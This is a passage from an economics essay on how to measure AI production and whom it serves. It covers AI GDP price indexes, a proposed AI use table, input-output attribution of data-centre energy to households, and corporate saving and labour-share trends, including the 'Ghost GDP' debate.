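The price index for services uses data on models sold through OpenRouter, an online marketplace. The data group models into tiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and record the cheapest model in each tier. A new tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so the index always compares prices for the same tiers. The price per token (roughly a fragment of a word) fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens at the same level of performance as a year earlier. But models' answers to benchmark questions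 also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Adjusted for this, a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much useful output (35 divided by 2.2), a price fall of 94%.

Spending on services rose 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying this by 16 gives growth in real services of about 39-fold. Training grew about ninefold, because the amount of computing grew 3.1-fold and better methods made each unit of computing nearly three times as effective.

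Combining services and training requires a choice of prices. By a rough calculation from these annual figures, the two together grew 27-fold at 2024 prices but only 16-fold at 2025 prices, because the fastest-growing product had become much cheaper by 2025. A Fisher index, which BEA also uses for GDP, takes the geometric mean of the two results, here 21-fold. AI GDP grows even faster because it subtracts inputs, which grow more slowly than output. For example, if output rises from 10 to 100 while inputs rise from 2 to 4, value added rises from 8 to 96, so it grows 12-fold while output grows tenfold.

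Korinek and McKelvey also express the result in 2023 dollars, which puts AI GDP in 2025 at $31.2 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy produced that year. Nobody would have bought so much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure does not measure what AI was worth to its users.

Better benchmark scores don't necessarily make a model more valuable to a particular customer. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 a year on AI to sort claims. When the price falls by 94%, the insurer keeps its budget the same and has the model write 16 times as much analysis of each claim. The index records a 16-fold rise in output, although the insurer may make almost the same decisions and its customers may notice no difference. An insurer that keeps using an expensive model when a cheaper one would be good enough benefits even less from the price fall.

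Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this problem, citing users who choose more powerful models than their simple tasks need. They calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final output, US real GDP growth would have been about 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They treat this as an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasured AI has yet materially changed headline GDP. Earlier research supports their caution. Official price indexes understated how fast semiconductor prices were falling, but economists who studied the later productivity slowdown concluded that measurement errors were too small to explain it.

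One reasonable argument for measuring AI production early is that AI could eventually replace labour. Better semiconductors and free websites still needed people's time and attention, which limited how much output they could add. The argument is strongest for finance ministries that rely on taxing wages, but it is about a possible future and does not make the 2,600% figure more meaningful today.

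The fall in prices also passes most of the island's gains to its customers. Korinek and McKelvey compare this with a country whose exports grow so much that their price collapses and the country gains little from the growth. People benefit from cheaper AI if the customers are patients and families, but if the customers are automated firms, the savings may only help those firms expand.

### Who the customers are

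AI GDP does not distinguish between these customers. It defines the "human economy" as everything off the island, so its present estimates count a chip factory with no employees as part of that economy, just as they count a family. Korinek and McKelvey intend to keep AI services that laboratories use for their own research on the island, but their estimate does not list these services separately. Their estimate starts from electricity, so it includes the computing behind free chatbots, which revenue figures leave out.

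An account built by BEA's method could do better, because use tables already separate household purchases from those of each industry. However, Highfill and colleagues describe results organised by producing industry. These would show how much value added and employment came from software publishing, but readers would need another table to see who bought the software.

Coyle and Poquiz focus on these missing purchases and recommend that statisticians collect transaction or administrative data on the AI services firms buy. Existing surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI, so a bakery that asks a chatbot for recipes and a bank that runs thousands of software agents would each count as one user. In two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. Even a survey of purchases would miss some AI, because software companies include it in search engines and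 office programs without a separate charge.

Coyle and Poquiz also doubt that tables of inputs and outputs can show how AI changes the way firms work. If such tables had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines and cotton, but not the rise of the factory. To measure that, statisticians would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers. The equivalents for AI could include a register of AI businesses and surveys of which tasks people still do. Coyle and Poquiz expect software spending to give some indication of how fast an "agentic workforce" is growing, but not of how its abilities are changing.

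Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a faster source of data. AI providers already count the tokens each customer uses. Under the proposal, they would convert these counts into a common unit, remove identifying details and report totals by the customer's industry and region. The US standards agency, NIST, would set the rules. The AI Intensity Index would show how heavily each industry uses AI, which surveys do not. In December 2025, for example, about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks, as did more than 35% of those in the information sector.

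A count of tokens still measures volume. A family's question about a medicine might take 1,000 tokens, while an agent repeatedly testing a piece of code might use 10 million, and the count doesn't show which was more useful. Classifying tokens by the customer's industry can also mislead. If the family asks through a health app, the provider's customer is the app company, so the index would record the tokens under software.

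In the longer term, Brookings would add a category to the industry accounts for AI services, including those that firms produce for themselves. An insurer that builds its own claims model would then appear as a user of AI, as would one that buys the service. Brookings also argues that firms' spending on building models mostly counts as an ordinary cost instead of investment. This seems overstated for in-house software and research, which already count as investment, but it is accurate for retraining staff and reorganising work.

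The proposal would also subtract hidden costs, such as greater exposure to hacking and losses to writers whose work developers use to train AI. These costs may be large, but estimating them would require the kind of judgement that made Nordhaus and Tobin's measure so uncertain. They would fit better in a separate table than in an account meant to show who uses AI.

### A use table for AI

A more informative account would sort AI output by type of user and by whether a person or a software agent requested it. The next table illustrates this for an economy that produces $150 billion of AI services and $100 billion of new models, leaving out exports.

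| $ billion | Households | Public services | Firms serving people | Firms supplying automated firms | AI developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services a person requested | 30 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Services an agent requested | 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 65 |
| Model training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 100 | 250 |

In this economy, households, public services and the firms that serve people use $120 billion of the $150 billion of services. In another economy, they might use only $30 billion, while firms that supply automated firms use the other $120 billion. An account that reported only the size of the AI sector would show $250 billion for both economies.

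The two rows for services need careful reading because the source of a request doesn't show whom the work helps. An agent that books a hospital scan helps a patient even though no person requested the computing, and a person can ask a model to design equipment for an automated factory. If agents made a growing share of requests, that would therefore be weak evidence that AI was serving human needs less. Growth mainly among firms supplying automated firms would be more worrying.

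To fill in the columns, statisticians would need to know each customer's type. Providers already separate consumer subscriptions from business accounts, and statisticians could match the business accounts to official registers that give each firm's industry. Companies that resell AI inside their own products would also have to report their customers. Otherwise, a family's use of AI through a health app would be counted as use by the software industry.

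The rows require data on purchases initiated by agents, so statisticians need a rule for which purchases count. Suppose a dispatcher asks an agent to plan a delivery route and the agent calls other models 1,000 times. It would be better to classify all 1,000 calls by the request that started them, because counting each call as an agent's request would make the agent row grow whenever software divided its work more finely. Standing instructions are harder to classify, since an agent might keep buying services for years after a manager switched it on. Statisticians could, for example, count a task as an agent's own if no person had requested or approved it in the past month. The cut-off would be arbitrary, but two statisticians with the same records would reach the same answer.

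The third requirement is the split between training and use, which Korinek and McKelvey had to assume. AI developers could supply it from their records of what each group of chips was doing. The boundary needs a rule here too. A model that writes practice problems for its successor is technically performing inference, but an accountant would treat the work as part of developing the new model. Recording it under training would keep a laboratory's research from being counted as service to customers.

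Collecting these data from a few large providers would be much cheaper than surveying millions of firms. But with so few providers, competitors could work out one company's sales from a detailed table, so statisticians might have to merge some cells or delay publication. Providers abroad would also have to report, or the table would leave out the AI that Americans buy from them.

The division between firms that serve people and firms that supply automated firms would remain the least certain part, because many firms do both. If a haulage company spends $10 million on AI and earns 70% of its revenue from supermarkets and 30% from chip factories, statisticians could assign $7 million to serving people and $3 million to supplying automated firms. But the chip factories might supply makers of hospital scanners, and statisticians could discover that only by following the sales further along the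 supply chain.

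## Attributing computing and energy to household consumption

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, traces sales between firms through every stage of production. For example, it can link a haulage company that delivers to a chip factory to a hospital scanner produced several sales later. It can estimate how much computing or energy was used to produce what households buy, including the amounts used by distant suppliers. Investment is difficult to account for because the standard method stops tracing when a firm buys an asset.

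### Leontief's method

A simple example economy has two industries, computing and consumer goods, and no government or foreign trade. Making one unit of computing uses 0.2 units of computing, since data-centre operators need computing to run their own systems. Making one unit of consumer goods uses 0.1 units of computing. Households buy 80 units of consumer goods, and firms invest in 40 units of computing, for example to train models they will use for years.

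Producing the 80 goods takes 8 units of computing, which brings the computing needed to 48 units. But producing those 48 units takes another 9.6, producing the 9.6 takes another 1.92, and so on. The total comes to 60.

Leontief's equation gets there in one step. Let x be the list of each industry's total output, y the list of final demand for each product, and A the table of inputs per unit of output. Output equals what industries use up plus what final buyers take:

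x = Ax + y, so x = (I − A)⁻¹y

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹, called the Leontief inverse, gives all the output, direct and indirect, that one unit of final demand requires. Multiplying that output by the energy each industry uses per unit of output (5 for computing and 1 for goods in this example) gives the energy needed to supply each final purchase.

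| | Per unit of computing sold to final buyers | Per unit of goods sold to final buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing required | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| Goods required | 0 | 1 |
| Energy required | 6.25 | 1.625 |

The 80 goods therefore account for 130 units of energy, and the 40 units of investment for 250.

| | Computing | Energy | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 10 | 130 | 34% |
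| Investment | 50 | 250 | 66% |
| Total | 60 | 380 | 100% |

Households buy no computing directly, but 50 of the 130 units of energy attributed to them power the computing that goods producers use. The household share of total energy also depends on how much firms invest in computing. If firms invested in 10 units of computing instead of 40, total energy would fall to 192.5 units and the household share would rise to 68%, although households would be buying the same goods, made in the same way.

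The two rows must add up to 380 because the method always assigns the whole footprint to final demand, as Chatterji, Fossas Tenas and Raphael (2025) prove in *Under the Hood of a Carbon Footprint Calculator*. The method only divides energy among types of final demand, including investment, so it cannot identify energy that serves nobody.

Chatterji and colleagues think it might be more natural to assign a footprint to those who earn income from production. If every unit in the example costs $1, value added is $48 in computing and $72 in goods. If each industry's income is assigned the energy that the industry and its customers use, income earned in computing accounts for 308 of the 380 units of energy. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for pollution, but purchases are the better starting point for judging whom production serves.

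### Treating capital as an input

An oven is as much an input to bread as flour is, but the standard method assigns the energy used to make the oven to investment and none of it to the bread. Researchers who trace carbon emissions and materials to consumers faced this problem well before the AI boom. Södersten, Wood and Hertwich (2018), in *Endogenizing Capital in MRIO Models*, addressed it by moving capital out of final demand and into the table of inputs.

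A flow matrix records the assets that each industry uses. A simpler technique, augmentation, treats capital as one product with the same mix of assets for every industry. According to *Consumption-based greenhouse gas emissions accounting with capital stock change*, the flow matrix is more accurate in theory, but most studies have used augmentation because it needs less data. The choice could matter a great deal for AI, because augmentation would assign a bakery and an AI laboratory the same mix of ovens and servers.

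If goods producers use all 40 units of new computing capital in the example, each unit of goods takes 0.5 units of that capital and 0.1 units of ordinary computing input. The energy attributed to each unit of goods rises from 1.625 to 4.75, so the 80 units that households consume account for all 380 units of energy.

Now suppose that the new capital only makes more computing. The part of the computing industry that supplies this expansion produces 50 units, uses up 10 and invests the other 40 in itself. Each unit of its output therefore requires another unit of its output, and this chain never reaches a final user. The Leontief inverse does not exist for such an industry. Households still account for 130 units of energy, and the other 250 have no final user.

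An analyst would see this only if the table listed the expanding part separately. If the table treats computing as one industry, that industry uses 52 of its 60 units of output itself, as inputs and capital, or 0.867 per unit. The inverse then exists. The industry sells only the remaining 8 units, all to goods producers, so the energy used to produce all 60 is attributed to those 8.

| Treatment of the new computing capital | Energy traced to households | Energy not traced to households |
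|---|---|---|
| Counted as final demand | 130 | 250 |
| Used by goods producers | 380 | 0 |
| Used only to make more computing, listed separately | 130 | 250 |
| Used only to make more computing, one computing industry | 380 | 0 |

The last line is a serious weakness for anyone trying to detect machine-to-machine production. Moving capital into the input table corrects the standard method when the capital serves people, but it can also assign households the energy of machines that do nothing for them.

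Chatterji and colleagues also warn that when an industry uses most of its own output, small errors in A can cause large errors in the inverse. The combined industry uses 0.867 units of its own output for each unit it produces, so it must produce 7.5 units for every unit it sells outside. If the true figure were 0.9, it would have to produce 10.

### Assigning capital over time

Capital lasts for years, so researchers must also decide when to assign it to consumers. *Material Efficiency and Circularity Goals to Achieve a Carbon-Neutral Society by 2050* explains that they can move either gross investment or only depreciation into the input table. Using gross investment assigns the whole cost of a new server to this year's consumers. Using depreciation spreads the cost over the server's life, but when the stock of equipment is growing fast, this leaves a large amount to assign to future consumers.

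*Linking the Environmental Pressures of China's Capital Development to Global Final Consumption* (Ye, Hertwich and colleagues, 2021) tracks assets year by year. It depreciates each year's investment at a constant rate, calculates the resources producers had used to make the depreciated part, and assigns those resources to consumption in the year the depreciation occurred.

With a 30% rate, the 250 units of energy in the example would be spread like this if goods producers used the capital. Households would receive 75 units in the year of purchase and 52.5 in the next, and about 208 over the first five years. In the first year their share of the economy's 380 units would be 54%, compared with 34% under the standard method and 100% with gross investment. (This ignores older equipment, which would add to the household total.)

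China acquired $36.7 trillion of capital from 1995 to 2015, only 35% of which had depreciated by 2015. Ye and colleagues could not yet say whose consumption the rest would serve. Leaving out the links over time and across borders between capital and the consumption it serves would have caused errors of −61% to +114% in China's footprints, depending on the resource or pollutant.

Results for other countries are less extreme but still large. Södersten and colleagues found that treating capital as an input raised the carbon footprint of consumption by up to 57% in some countries, and tripled it for some types of product. Södersten's doctoral thesis, *Endogenising capital in multi-regional input-output models* (2019), reports that the footprints of services rose much more than those of other products, because services use buildings and equipment that standard footprints leave out. In *Capital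 in the American carbon, energy, and material footprint* (2020), Berrill, Miller and colleagues attributed 19% of the 2012 US energy footprint to capital that the economy used up. Housing, defence, education, transport fuels and hospitals had the largest capital footprints.

Most of that list consists of things people use, which is reassuring about past investment. We can infer much less from it about AI. Each of these studies ends with household or government consumption, so the researchers had to assume that capital eventually serves somebody, which nobody would dispute for houses and roads.

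### How much electricity data centres use

Electricity is the best-measured physical input to AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI-focused centres used 50% more. The American estimates in the table come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which combines equipment shipments with the power each device draws.

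| | Terawatt-hours (TWh) | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 415 | 1.5% |
| World, 2025 | 485 | 1.7% |
| World, 2030 (projection) | 950 | about 3% |
| United States, 2024 | 192 | 4.7% |
| United States, 2030 (projection) | 649 | 11.8% |

The 2024 world figure comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and the 2025 share uses the world total of 28,200 TWh in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. In November the IEA again projected that data-centre demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

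These totals are uncertain too. Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 TWh for the United States in 2030. Canary Media cites a report that put American use in 2025 at nearly 313 TWh, which is 121 TWh more than Smith and colleagues' figure for 2024. If the IEA is right that world use rose by only 70 TWh, growth cannot explain the whole gap, so the estimates must differ in method or coverage. For instance, Smith and colleagues leave out cryptocurrency mining.

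Neither total shows who benefits from the electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year: 20 for services that households buy, 40 for business customers and 40 for training models. Suppose also that three-quarters of what the business customers produce eventually goes to households and the rest to investment. Households then account for 50 GWh, which is the 20 for services they buy plus 30 of the 40 for business customers. If the new models serve households and businesses in the same proportions, about 33 GWh of the training electricity can also be attributed to households, bringing their total to about 83. If the models mainly help to develop other models, the total stays near 50.

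The number of people using AI is a poor measure of how much of its computing and energy use serves households. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data-centre electricity. Generating video or running a software agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text query. A company's agents could therefore use more electricity in an afternoon than a family's questions do in a year, and a small group of customers could account for most of the growth in electricity use.

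Servers also use electricity while waiting for requests. In their main scenario for 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering requests work at 20% of capacity, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If power rises in proportion to use, such a server draws an average of 36% of its rated power, and uses nearly half of that electricity while waiting. An analyst could divide the idle electricity among customers according to their actual use or the capacity reserved for them. The second method seems fairer when one customer pays to keep servers ready for sudden peaks in demand.

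### A published attribution

The closest published estimate covers emissions from digital industries as a whole. Axenbeck, Kunkel and colleagues traced the emissions behind hardware, communications and IT services to final buyers (*Between 2010 and 2021, global emissions from digital technologies were largely obscured*, 2026). In 2021, investment accounted for 46.7% of these emissions and household consumption for 39.6%. The rest came from government, non-profit organisations and changes in inventories.

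Axenbeck and colleagues first had to identify the digital products inside other products. A car may contain hundreds or thousands of chips, but the standard method attributes the emissions from making those chips to cars. They isolated the part of each product's supply chain that passes through a digital industry. In the two-industry economy, this would separate the 50 units of energy used to provide computing for households' goods from the 80 units that goods producers use themselves. Households would then account for 50 of the 300 units used to provide computing, or 17%.

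Adding up the emissions of several digital industries risks double counting, because the emissions of software already include those of the computers it runs on. Axenbeck and colleagues therefore removed each industry's contribution before calculating the next. They found that 42% of digital emissions were embodied in non-digital products sold to final buyers, up from 36% in 2010. A count of households' phones, computers and subscriptions would miss these emissions.

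The household figure of 39.6% probably understates how much digital production eventually serves households, because the study counts investment as final demand. A hospital's computers and a phone company's masts count as investment even though patients and callers use them. The study cannot show how much of the 46.7% attributed to investment would move to households, but it suggests treating digital capital as an input in future work.

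These percentages also do not apply to the 485 TWh, because between 77% and 87% of the emissions came from the digital industries' suppliers rather than from the industries' own fuel or purchased energy. The figures therefore depend heavily on how and where factories made the hardware, much of it phones and other devices outside data centres.

### Why the tables fit data centres poorly

The European tables that Axenbeck and colleagues used divide each economy into 64 industries. Their IT-services class includes both consultants and companies that sell computing, which can distort the result. Suppose the class sells $100 million of consultancy, which uses 10 GWh of electricity, and $20 million of computing, which uses 100 GWh. The table divides the 110 GWh in proportion to sales, so it assigns about 92 GWh to the consultants' customers instead of 10, and about 18 GWh to the computing customers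 instead of 100. If the consultants' customers are mainly shops and hospitals and the computing customers are mainly AI developers, the table will greatly overstate how much of the electricity serves people.

Other tables also put very different products in the same class. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) used a global database in which computers share a class with photocopiers and cash registers. It found that digital industries sold a large and growing amount to one another. A rise in machine-to-machine production would create this pattern, but the pattern also appears whenever companies outsource work they used to do themselves.

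Estimating physical quantities from spending adds another error. *Pursuing More Sustainable Energy Consumption by Analyzing Sectoral Direct and Indirect Energy* (2020), a study of Malaysia, converted energy spending into quantities using uniform average prices, but large users often pay less per unit. If a data centre and a group of bakeries each spend $1 million on electricity, at $50 and $150 per megawatt-hour, they use 20,000 and about 6,700 megawatt-hours. Using the average price, an analyst would assign about 13,300 to each. Energy used by free chatbots is even harder to attribute to households because there is no household payment to trace.

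Cloud services also cross borders more easily than electricity does. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data-centre electricity use, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), but their customers live all over the world. A family in Kenya might pay an Irish subsidiary for a chatbot that runs in Virginia. Unless the subsidiary's payment to its American parent appears in the trade data, the table will attribute Irish electricity to the family and the Virginian electricity to someone else. Physical goods show how large the gap between production and consumption can be. China produced 48.8% of the emissions behind digital products in 2021, but its own final demand accounted for only 30%.

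The tables also predate the spread of generative AI. Those in the study by Axenbeck and colleagues end in 2021, and those in the study by Roussilhe and colleagues end in 2022. An analyst who applies them to 2026 assumes that cloud companies still sell to the same mix of customers.

Even a current and detailed table would show only who paid whom, not how the buyers used what they bought. Roussilhe and colleagues found that oil and gas companies accounted for about 2% of digital industries' sales on average between 2000 and 2022, and that these sales rose from about $20 billion to $48 billion a year. They could not determine how the companies used the technology or whether it increased production. If it did, the extra fuel might heat homes or power another data centre.

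Data-centre operators could remove some of these errors, those caused by prices and broad industry classes, by reporting the megawatt-hours used for each type of customer alongside the use table for AI services proposed earlier. These reports could appear within months. For training, operators would also need to record which models each run produced and who later used them. An auditor could then assign each run's electricity to the models' users as they used them, and see how much went into models used only by other AI developers.

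## Corporate saving and the income that households do not receive

In the example economy with AI services, GDP doubles between Year 1 and Year 10, but households receive 80 in both years and companies keep the rest. Corporate saving, also called retained earnings, is the profit that companies have left after paying interest, tax and dividends. Measured before depreciation, it rises from 20% of GDP to 60% in this economy. A rise that large would be hard to miss in a country's statistics, so corporate saving is an obvious candidate for a warning sign. Its main weakness is that it also changes for reasons unrelated to whom production serves.

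### From GDP to household income

Suppose a country with no foreign trade has a GDP of 100, and companies produce all of it. In a real economy, taxes, benefits and interest also move income between production and households.

| | Households | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from production | 53 (wages) | 40 (profit) | 7 (taxes on production) |
| Interest | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Dividends | +10 | −10 | 0 |
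| Corporate tax | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Household taxes | −14 | 0 | +14 |
| Benefits | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| Disposable income | 65 | 22 | 13 |

The last row still adds up to 100, because every payment leaves one sector and reaches another. Households can consume their 65 or save it, and the government can spend its 13 on schools and hospitals. Companies have no final consumption, so their 22 is all saving. If their equipment loses 15 in value during the year, their net saving is 7.

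In the example economy, net corporate saving rises from 10 to 50, or from 11% of NDP to 38%, which is a smaller rise than in the gross figure but still very large. The net figure is better for judging whether companies are accumulating wealth, while the gross figure is better for judging how much spending they control, because a company can use money set aside to replace worn-out ovens to buy servers instead.

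### The global rise in corporate saving

Corporate saving had already risen across much of the world before the AI boom. In *The Global Rise of Corporate Saving*, Chen, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2017) used national accounts and data on individual firms, and found that corporate saving funded nearly two-thirds of the world's investment by the mid-2010s. In the early 1980s, household saving had funded most of it.

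Companies' share of investment did not rise to match, so as a group they went from borrowing to lending. For example, a corporate sector that saves 8 and invests 10 must borrow 2, but if it saves 12 and still invests 10, it has 2 to lend. According to NBER's summary of the paper (2017), this happened in most industries and most countries, while household saving declined. Labour's share of income had fallen and profits had risen, and companies did not pay out all of the extra profit as dividends.

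Chen and colleagues also built a model of the whole economy to see what could have caused the shift. In the model, lower real interest rates, cheaper investment goods and lower corporate taxes together produced changes about as large as those in the data. This explanation is only partly reassuring. None of the three causes requires production to serve people less, but cheaper equipment also gives firms a reason to replace workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace them much faster.

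### Profits and pay in the United States

GSFM's *Corporate Profits Before Taxes As A Share Of Nominal GDP* (2026) put American pre-tax profits at an annual rate of $4.83 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, or 14.9% of GDP, the highest share since the data began in 1947. BEA reported a further rise of $206 billion in the third quarter. Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026) put after-tax profits at 12.2% of GDP that quarter, compared with 5.8% in 2000.

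AI is only part of the reason profits have risen. Baker reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% in computers and electronics, but also 590% in fossil fuels and 111% in retail, while GDP in current dollars rose 53.5%. Some of the recent increase was also a one-off. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that companies received refunds in the second quarter for tariffs that the Supreme Court had ruled illegal.

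Workers' share of income has fallen to a record low on two measures, although the published figures differ by more than ten percentage points.

| Measure of pay | Recent share | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | At least half in every year since 1929 |
| Share of output in non-farm business | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) |
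| KPMG's share | 61.9% (published February 2026) | 66.6% (1982) |

The first figure comes from International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is GDP measured by the income approach, so it includes depreciation and taxes on production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a narrower total. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* that this measure divides labour compensation by the value added of non-farm businesses, which leaves out government. Popular Information, which gives the figure for 2000, calls the same measure a share of GDP.

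Fortune (2026) also describes the KPMG figures as shares of GDP, but they look like shares of national income, which excludes depreciation. Depreciation is roughly a sixth of US GDP, so pay that is 51% of GDP is about 61% of GDP after depreciation. An AI boom that raises depreciation could therefore lower pay's share of GDP more than its share of national income.

Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's share of income as having stayed near 60%. In non-farm business it has fallen 11 percentage points since 2000, a decline large enough to test one step in their argument. Household consumption has nevertheless stayed at around 70% of GDP, so falling labour shares have not yet cut households off from output. Households also receive dividends, interest, business income and benefits, and they can save less.

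Brown reports that households saved 4.1% of their disposable income in October. If they consume about 70% of GDP, their disposable income is roughly 73% of GDP, ignoring the interest they pay on debts. In the example economy, this share falls from 80% to 40%.

Retained earnings have not followed profits to a new high relative to GDP either, at least through 2025. FRED's *Corporate business* series shows that American companies retained $953 billion after tax and depreciation in 2021 and $1,285 billion in 2025. That is a 35% increase, but GDP in current dollars grew by roughly 30%, so retained earnings stayed close to 4% of GDP. In Year 10 of the example economy, by contrast, net corporate saving is 25% of GDP.

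The 2025 figure is about a third of that year's pre-tax profits, so most of the profit went to tax and dividends. That share may have changed in 2026, since pre-tax profits in the second quarter were 30% higher than a year earlier, according to FRED.

### What else moves corporate saving

Suppose a company earns 100 in profit before tax and depreciation, and its equipment loses 15 in value each year. The table shows the effect on its saving if its managers or the government change one thing.

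| | Tax | Dividends | Gross saving | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Company buys back shares instead of paying dividends | 20 | 0 | 80 | 65 |
| Government halves the tax | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| Equipment wears faster, and company cuts dividends to replace it | 20 | 30 | 50 | 25 |
| Company borrows 100 to build a data centre | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Buybacks distort the figure most. Shareholders receive 40 in cash whether the company pays a dividend or buys back shares, but national accountants treat a dividend as income and a buyback as a trade in financial assets. Switching to buybacks therefore doubles the company's gross saving and lowers household income by 40. If the shareholders spend the money, household consumption is the same as before, and the accounts show households spending 40 more than they earned. Corporate saving rises by 40 and household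 saving falls by 40, so their total does not change. Analysts can deal with the problem by using that total or by assigning retained earnings to shareholders as income.

Shareholders can also spend gains that no company has paid out. If a family earns $60,000 and sells $20,000 of shares that have risen in value, it can spend $80,000. National accountants still record $60,000 of income because they don't count capital gains. But the buyer of the shares has $20,000 less to spend, unless the buyer is a company or would have saved the money anyway.

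In the fourth row of the table, gross saving rises but the company accumulates no more than before. Households are still harmed, because shareholders lose 10 in dividends. This case could become common if AI companies have to keep replacing chips, as Carpinelli and colleagues expect.

Profit shifting can also change a country's total retained profits, depending on whether statisticians include foreign subsidiaries. Suppose an American company moves a patent that earns $10 billion a year to an Irish subsidiary that pays no dividends. Retained profits in American domestic industries fall by $10 billion. But a total that includes profits abroad stays the same, because accountants attribute a foreign subsidiary's retained profits to its owner.

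The choice of series seems to have made a large difference in the third quarter of 2025. *US Corporate Profits Revised Higher in Q3* (Gabriel, 2026) reported that undistributed profits rose 14.9% from the previous quarter, while dividends rose only 0.1%. Undistributed profits rose 1.9% in domestic industries alone, according to FRED's *GDI* series, and fell 1.2% at non-financial companies, according to its *Net value added of nonfinancial corporate business* series. The vintages of the data differ, but a reader could have concluded that companies were keeping much more profit or slightly less, depending on the series.

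The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for anyone tracking AI. The company borrows 100 to build a data centre and its saving doesn't change, because national accountants count neither the loan as income nor the investment as a current cost. A growing AI laboratory could even have negative saving. Suppose it earns $10 billion from customers and spends $25 billion on wages and computing, including $12 billion to train models that it will use for years. If it treats all its spending as a current cost, its own accounts show a loss of $15 billion. National accountants count the models as $12 billion of output, so they record saving of −$3 billion before depreciation, even though the laboratory has invested $12 billion with money from lenders and new shareholders.

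Retained profits of non-financial companies fell from an annual rate of $870 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $744 billion in the first quarter of 2026, even though AI investment was booming. Low corporate saving is therefore not evidence that companies are building little for themselves.

Borrowing and retaining profits differ in how much influence they give people over the economy. A family that lends to a data-centre company first receives the income, then chooses to give up some consumption. It can stop lending or ask for a higher return. When the company uses its own profits, no household makes that decision, although shareholders can in principle replace the managers.

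### "Ghost GDP" and Citadel's reply

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an essay with Alap Shah about an economic crisis caused by successful AI. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the opening, which describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the stock market has fallen 38%. Companies have replaced office workers with AI agents and spent the savings on more computing, which leads to more layoffs. People who lost well-paid jobs can no longer pay their mortgages.

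The essay calls the resulting output "Ghost GDP", which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* as output that benefits the owners of computing but never circulates through the human consumer economy.

The process might start when an insurer replaces claims staff who cost $10 million a year with $2 million of computing from a data centre that has no employees or suppliers. The insurer's profit rises by $8 million and the data centre's by $2 million. GDP does not change, but $10 million of income has moved from households to companies. If the former staff cut their spending by $10 million, somebody else must spend $10 million more or other firms will lose sales.

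In a report for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, Frank Flight replied that the scenario works only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. In practice, companies reinvest their profits, distribute them or pay them in tax, and the recipients spend them. AI also lowers costs. If competition forces the insurer to cut premiums by $8 million, its customers have that much more to spend on other things.

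Flight also doubted that mass displacement was close. Job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier, and daily use of generative AI at work was stable. Replacing office workers on a large scale would need far more computing than firms now use, which would push up its price. Firms have no reason to automate a task once the computing costs more than a person.

Events since February mostly support Flight on timing. The labour share of non-farm business fell from 53.7% to 52.8% between the first and second quarters, but consumer spending kept growing and GDP grew at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter. This is weak evidence about 2028, especially since Flight's argument relies partly on how AI was being used early in the year.

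### What the identity settles

Flight is right that output must go somewhere. In national accounts every unit of output has a buyer, if only because accountants treat unsold goods as an investment by the firm that made them. If a bakery bakes $300 of bread and sells $250, the other $50 counts as an addition to its inventories, provided the bread does not spoil. The bakery will bake less next time, so output that nobody wants soon stops being part of GDP.

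The identity holds even if the buyer is not a person. The insurer and the data centre could use their extra $10 million in several ways.

| Use of the extra profit | Who buys the output | Effect on what people consume |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends that shareholders spend | Households | Rises now |
| Tax that pays for hospital care | Government, for patients | Rises now |
| Ovens for a bakery | A firm that serves people | May rise later |
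| Chips for designing more chips | An automated firm | May never rise |
| Bank deposits that nobody borrows | Nobody, so sales fall | Falls as output shrinks |

Flight's reply rules out the last row, unless a great many companies hoard cash at once, but not the fourth, because "reinvested" covers both the ovens and the chips. The fourth row is also closer to Citrini's own scenario, in which companies spend their savings on computing. That spending supports demand, so the collapse in the essay requires another cause, such as the mortgage defaults. An economy could instead keep growing while households get a shrinking share of it.

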